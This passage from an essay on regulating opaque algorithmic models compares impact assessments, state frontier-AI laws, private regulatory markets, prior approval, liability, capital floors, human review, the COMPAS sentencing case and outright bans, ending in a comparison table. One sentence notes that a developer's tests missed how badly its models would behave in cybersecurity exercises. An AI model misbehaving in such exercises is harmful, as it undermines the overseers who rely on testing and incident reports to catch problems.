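Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that US manufacturing plants subject to them reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. But she could measure those releases in pounds, and without a comparable measure of the harm models do, it is difficult to tell a careful plan from mere paperwork.

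An impact assessment is a duty of this kind. Before using a model, a firm has to describe whom the model might affect and what the firm will do about it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst expects firms to use their discretion to weaken the assessments, since they want to make money and avoid liability. But he thinks the assessments would still be worth having, because lawmakers could learn from the documents they produce even if compliance were patchy. This hope is more modest than the one in his 2017 talk, and probably more realistic.

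Three US states have adopted process duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties that begin in New York on 1 January 2027 for large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and may be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

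Incident reports may be the most valuable of these duties, because officials can learn from them about problems nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's own tests, for instance, did not show how badly its models would behave in the cybersecurity exercises. A framework is less useful if the developer can decide what goes into it. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework can't tell whether the framework was any good.

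Someone also has to choose and pay the auditors. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require firms to buy their services. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and check whether each regulator achieves them. The private regulators would compete to develop better methods, for instance software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark argue that this keeps value judgements with elected governments, whereas current policy often leaves them to industry bodies that write technical standards.

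Firms might shop for the most lenient regulator, as issuers of mortgage bonds shopped for credit ratings before 2008. Government checks on the private regulators should limit this where the outcome is easy to measure, like fraud, but will limit it much less where the outcome is something like "no unjustifiable disparate impact", because the private regulator would then decide what is justifiable. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would buy the services.

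Process duties restore little prediction. They help with the normative questions that a design record can reveal, and share its blind spots.

### Approval before use and liability afterwards

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency modelled on the US drug regulator. It would sort algorithms by how complex and dangerous they are, set standards, and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before use. He doubted that courts could handle the harms from algorithms case by case.

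Prior approval makes a firm show that its model is safe before selling it, instead of leaving a refused applicant to sue and show that it is unsafe. The agency can also ask about the model's goal and the alternatives the firm rejected while the firm still needs permission, which is when it is most likely to answer. But approval relies on tests, which make the model's outputs predictable only under conditions like those tested. A lender that retrains its tree-based model every quarter would need new approval each time, unless the agency decided which changes were small enough to ignore. For a language model, the agency could realistically approve particular uses, such as giving medical advice, but not the whole model.

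Liability rules don't require officials to understand or predict a model's behavior. If a lender has to pay for the harm its model does, it has a reason to find the model's faults itself. The victim doesn't have to show that the lender was careless under strict liability, but does under negligence, which brings back the need for design records.

But many harms from scoring are small, scattered and invisible to the people who suffer them. Suppose a faulty model costs 10,000 applicants £200 each, and one in 100 notices and wins compensation. The lender pays £20,000 for £2 million of harm. Rudin similarly complains that in criminal justice, a prisoner can serve extra years because of an error in a risk score while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

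Blattner and colleagues give a further reason not to rely on penalties after the event. If a bank's loans go bad, the regulator can't easily tell whether a poor model or a poor economy was to blame. A bank that fears being fined for bad luck may refuse people who would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues suggest combining fines with audits of the model before the bank uses it.

### Limiting the damage

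Financial supervisors have begun to consider accepting some opacity and limiting its consequences. In a Financial Stability Institute paper that gives only their own views, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest waivers for models that don't fully meet a supervisor's standard of explainability. A model would qualify only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fell only a little short of the standard. In return, the bank would accept more frequent testing, closer monitoring and human oversight. It might also install circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.

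They are warier of opaque models that calculate a bank's capital. As a compromise, they propose allowing these models only for some kinds of loan, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce the capital it must hold. Suppose the standard formulas require £100 million and the bank's model calculates £60 million. With the 72.5% floor in the current Basel rules, the bank must hold £72.5 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for opaque models, it would have to hold £85 million.

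A floor does not restore the supervisor's ability to predict the model's outputs or find the normative questions. It works anyway, because the supervisor knows the worst the model can do to the bank's capital, whatever happens inside the model. But the bank loses part of the benefit of a better model. The method also requires a quantity that can be capped, and there is no obvious equivalent for unfair refusals or bad medical advice.

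Human review is a more familiar safeguard, but supervisors are starting to doubt it. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, think keeping overall accountability is more important than human review. The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) point out in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that a reviewer has to justify accepting or rejecting the model's prediction. If she doesn't understand the prediction, she can't give the person affected a better reason for relying on it than the model could.

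A Wisconsin case shows how little a human decision-maker may add. In 2013, police arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Chesterman (2020) recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that the judge cited a high COMPAS score among his reasons for a six-year sentence. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program had reached the score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score had not been "determinative". For future cases, it required a written warning to judges about the software's limitations, but such a warning doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give a particular score.

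### Forbidding opaque models in some decisions

Chesterman separates three objections to opaque decisions because each needs a different remedy. Some decisions are worse than they should be, and better testing can improve them. Others rely on forbidden grounds such as race, and call for audits. A third group would be illegitimate even if they were accurate and unbiased, because the person affected is entitled to a decision-maker who can give reasons and answer for them. His clearest example is court judgments, since an appeal court reviews the judge's reasons and can't do so if there are none. He thinks the right remedy for this third group may be to keep machines from making the decisions.

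This argument holds however accurate the model becomes, so it is stronger than most objections to opaque models. But it doesn't cover every opaque program. Rudin describes COMPAS as secret and perhaps not very complicated, so a court could have dealt with Loomis's complaint by ordering the company to disclose the program. The case for a ban is strongest for a model that nobody could explain even after full disclosure.

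Sarid and Ben-Zvi extend the concern to public agencies that decide on benefits, immigration or bail. They argue that giving someone adequate reasons is part of respecting her as an agent, so something of moral value is lost each time an agency relies on a prediction it can't explain. The sociologist Max Weber thought modern people live in a "disenchanted" world, in which they believe they could find out why anything happens if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry that if agencies rely on inscrutable models for enough decisions, citizens may come to experience government as something closer to fate.

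They say more accurate and efficient services may well justify the drawbacks of opaque models, provided that governments accept those drawbacks consciously, and they do not call for a ban. They also exempt models whose outputs a person can check, such as a program that matches a face to a photograph. That exemption could give rules a workable boundary. An agency could use an opaque model to flag a benefit claim that needs attention, if an official then established from the file whether the claim was valid and gave reasons that didn't mention the model. The official would be checking a fact, but a judge who reads a risk score cannot check its prediction about the future.

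A ban removes the need to predict the model's outputs or find the normative questions it raises, but it also gives up everything the model could have done. It leaves the decision with people, whose reasons may be rationalisations. A ban therefore suits decisions in which giving reasons is part of what the state owes the person.

### Matching the rule to the decision

The choice among these designs depends on whether mistakes can be reversed, as well as on the size of the stakes. Officials can reasonably learn from mistakes when a lender can reconsider a wrongful refusal the next week, but not when the mistake is a prison sentence. Designs that rely on tests need the model and its use to stay fairly stable. Designs that measure success need agreement about the goal, because someone has to choose the measure. Where people disagree, readable models and process duties are more useful because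 they make the disagreement visible.

| Design | What it restores | Stakes it suits | Must errors be reversible? | Must use be stable? | Must people agree on the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models only | Much of the prediction, and questions about grounds | High | No | No | No |
| Targeted audit | Prediction of one feared effect | Moderate to high | No, if the audit comes before use | Yes | Yes |
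| Outcome test | Prediction of rates, and questions about the groups compared | Any | Yes, if the test comes after use | Yes | Yes |
| Process duties and incident reports | Some questions, little prediction | High | Preferably | No | No |
| Prior approval | Prediction in tested conditions, and some questions | High | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | Neither | Low to moderate | Money must be able to repair the harm | No | Yes, on what counts as harm |
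| Floors and circuit breakers | Neither | High, where someone can cap the loss | No, if the cap holds | No | Yes, on what to cap |
| Ban on opaque models | Neither, since no opaque model remains | Highest, where reasons are owed | No | No | No |
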